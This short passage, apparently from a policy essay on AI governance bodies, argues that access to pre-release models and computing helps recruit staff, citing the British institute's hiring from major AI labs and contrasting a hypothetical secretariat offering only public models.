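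Access to AI models and computing also matters for recruitment. The British institute advertises pre-release models, ample computing and the chance to publish, and it has recruited people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who could have earned more by staying. A secretariat that offered a good tax-free salary but only public AI models to work with would struggle to hire the same people.
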